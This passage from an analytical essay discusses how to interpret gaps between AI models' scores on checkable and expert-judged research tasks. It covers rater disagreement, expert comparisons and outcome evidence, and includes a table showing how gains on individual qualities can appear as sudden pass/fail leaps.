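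### What each view would conclude

Suppose that a new model's research proposals now score as well as those of human experts, but nobody has carried any of them out.

Someone who treats disagreement as error would add raters until the average score was precise. If the model's proposals still scored as well as the experts', that person would conclude that they were equally good. The conclusion is justified only if the raters' mistakes were independent. The first reviewers in Si and colleagues' study may all have overrated the same attractive features, in which case their mistakes were not independent.

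People who want to preserve disagreement would ask which experts had changed their ratings, because the gap might have closed for theorists but not for experimentalists.

Those who compare models with human experts would be the most willing to accept the result, because the model has met the standard that a funder already applies to people. But they couldn't tell from the result how good the model is. In the earlier example, a model that was always right scored below an ordinary human because the panel was often wrong.

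People who favor judging AI by written criteria and later outcomes would conclude that the model can satisfy the criteria, and would wait for the experiments before saying more.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the decision. A funder choosing between the model and a human adviser for one round of small grants could reasonably rely on the comparison with experts, if tests with planted errors and a rival panel revealed no special weakness. Someone proposing to let AI direct a research programme without expert review would need evidence from outcomes, because a shared mistake could affect every project with no reviewer to catch it.

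### If the gap stays open

A gap that stays open would show that models fall short of one panel's standards on one set of tasks. Planted errors can strengthen this evidence, because a model that picks a design with a known flaw, as in *Tampered ML*, has made an error and not just shown a difference in taste.

Models could be improving even if the gap stayed open. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, on reproducing an experiment from a well-known AI safety paper. The author listed 14 requirements for a correct program and scored three attempts by each model. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed overall, so a pass/fail score would suggest a sudden leap, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. Some of the later failures came from small errors, such as a missing minus sign that made two opponents in a game cooperate.

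Simple arithmetic can produce the same pattern on judged tasks. Suppose a proposal needs ten qualities to be acceptable, and a model supplies each independently with the same probability.

| Chance of supplying each quality | Chance of an acceptable proposal |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

A funder who saw one proposal from each of the first two models would probably reject both and notice no progress. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and they may have been in the same position. Scores for each quality would show whether models were getting closer. But the 500-lines example is only one task, and its author could list the requirements because it was already possible to describe a correct program. Experts may not be able to list what makes a research question important.

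According to the post, some researchers treat the gap as evidence that AI is further from being able to do a junior researcher's job. An open gap supports this if the job requires the judged tasks and if models' partial scores on those tasks are rising slowly. A long run of failures on a pass/fail test is much weaker evidence.

An open gap would also not show that the lack of an automatic check had caused it. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* left that question unsettled. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* adds that a task may look impossible to check only because current attempts are so poor. The earliest models' programs were so far from correct that the 14 requirements could barely have separated better attempts from worse ones. The list became a useful measure once models began to produce partly working programs.

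Finally, the gap could stay open because of how evaluators measure it. In the invented example, a model that passed every checkable task and reproduced the panel consensus exactly would score 1.00 on the checkable tasks and 0.85 on the judged ones, so the raw gap would remain at 0.15 however good later models became. If a later model's ratings were more accurate than the panel's, its judged score could fall. An evaluator who suspected this could fund a random sample of the proposals that the model rated highly and the panel rejected, and see how they turned out.
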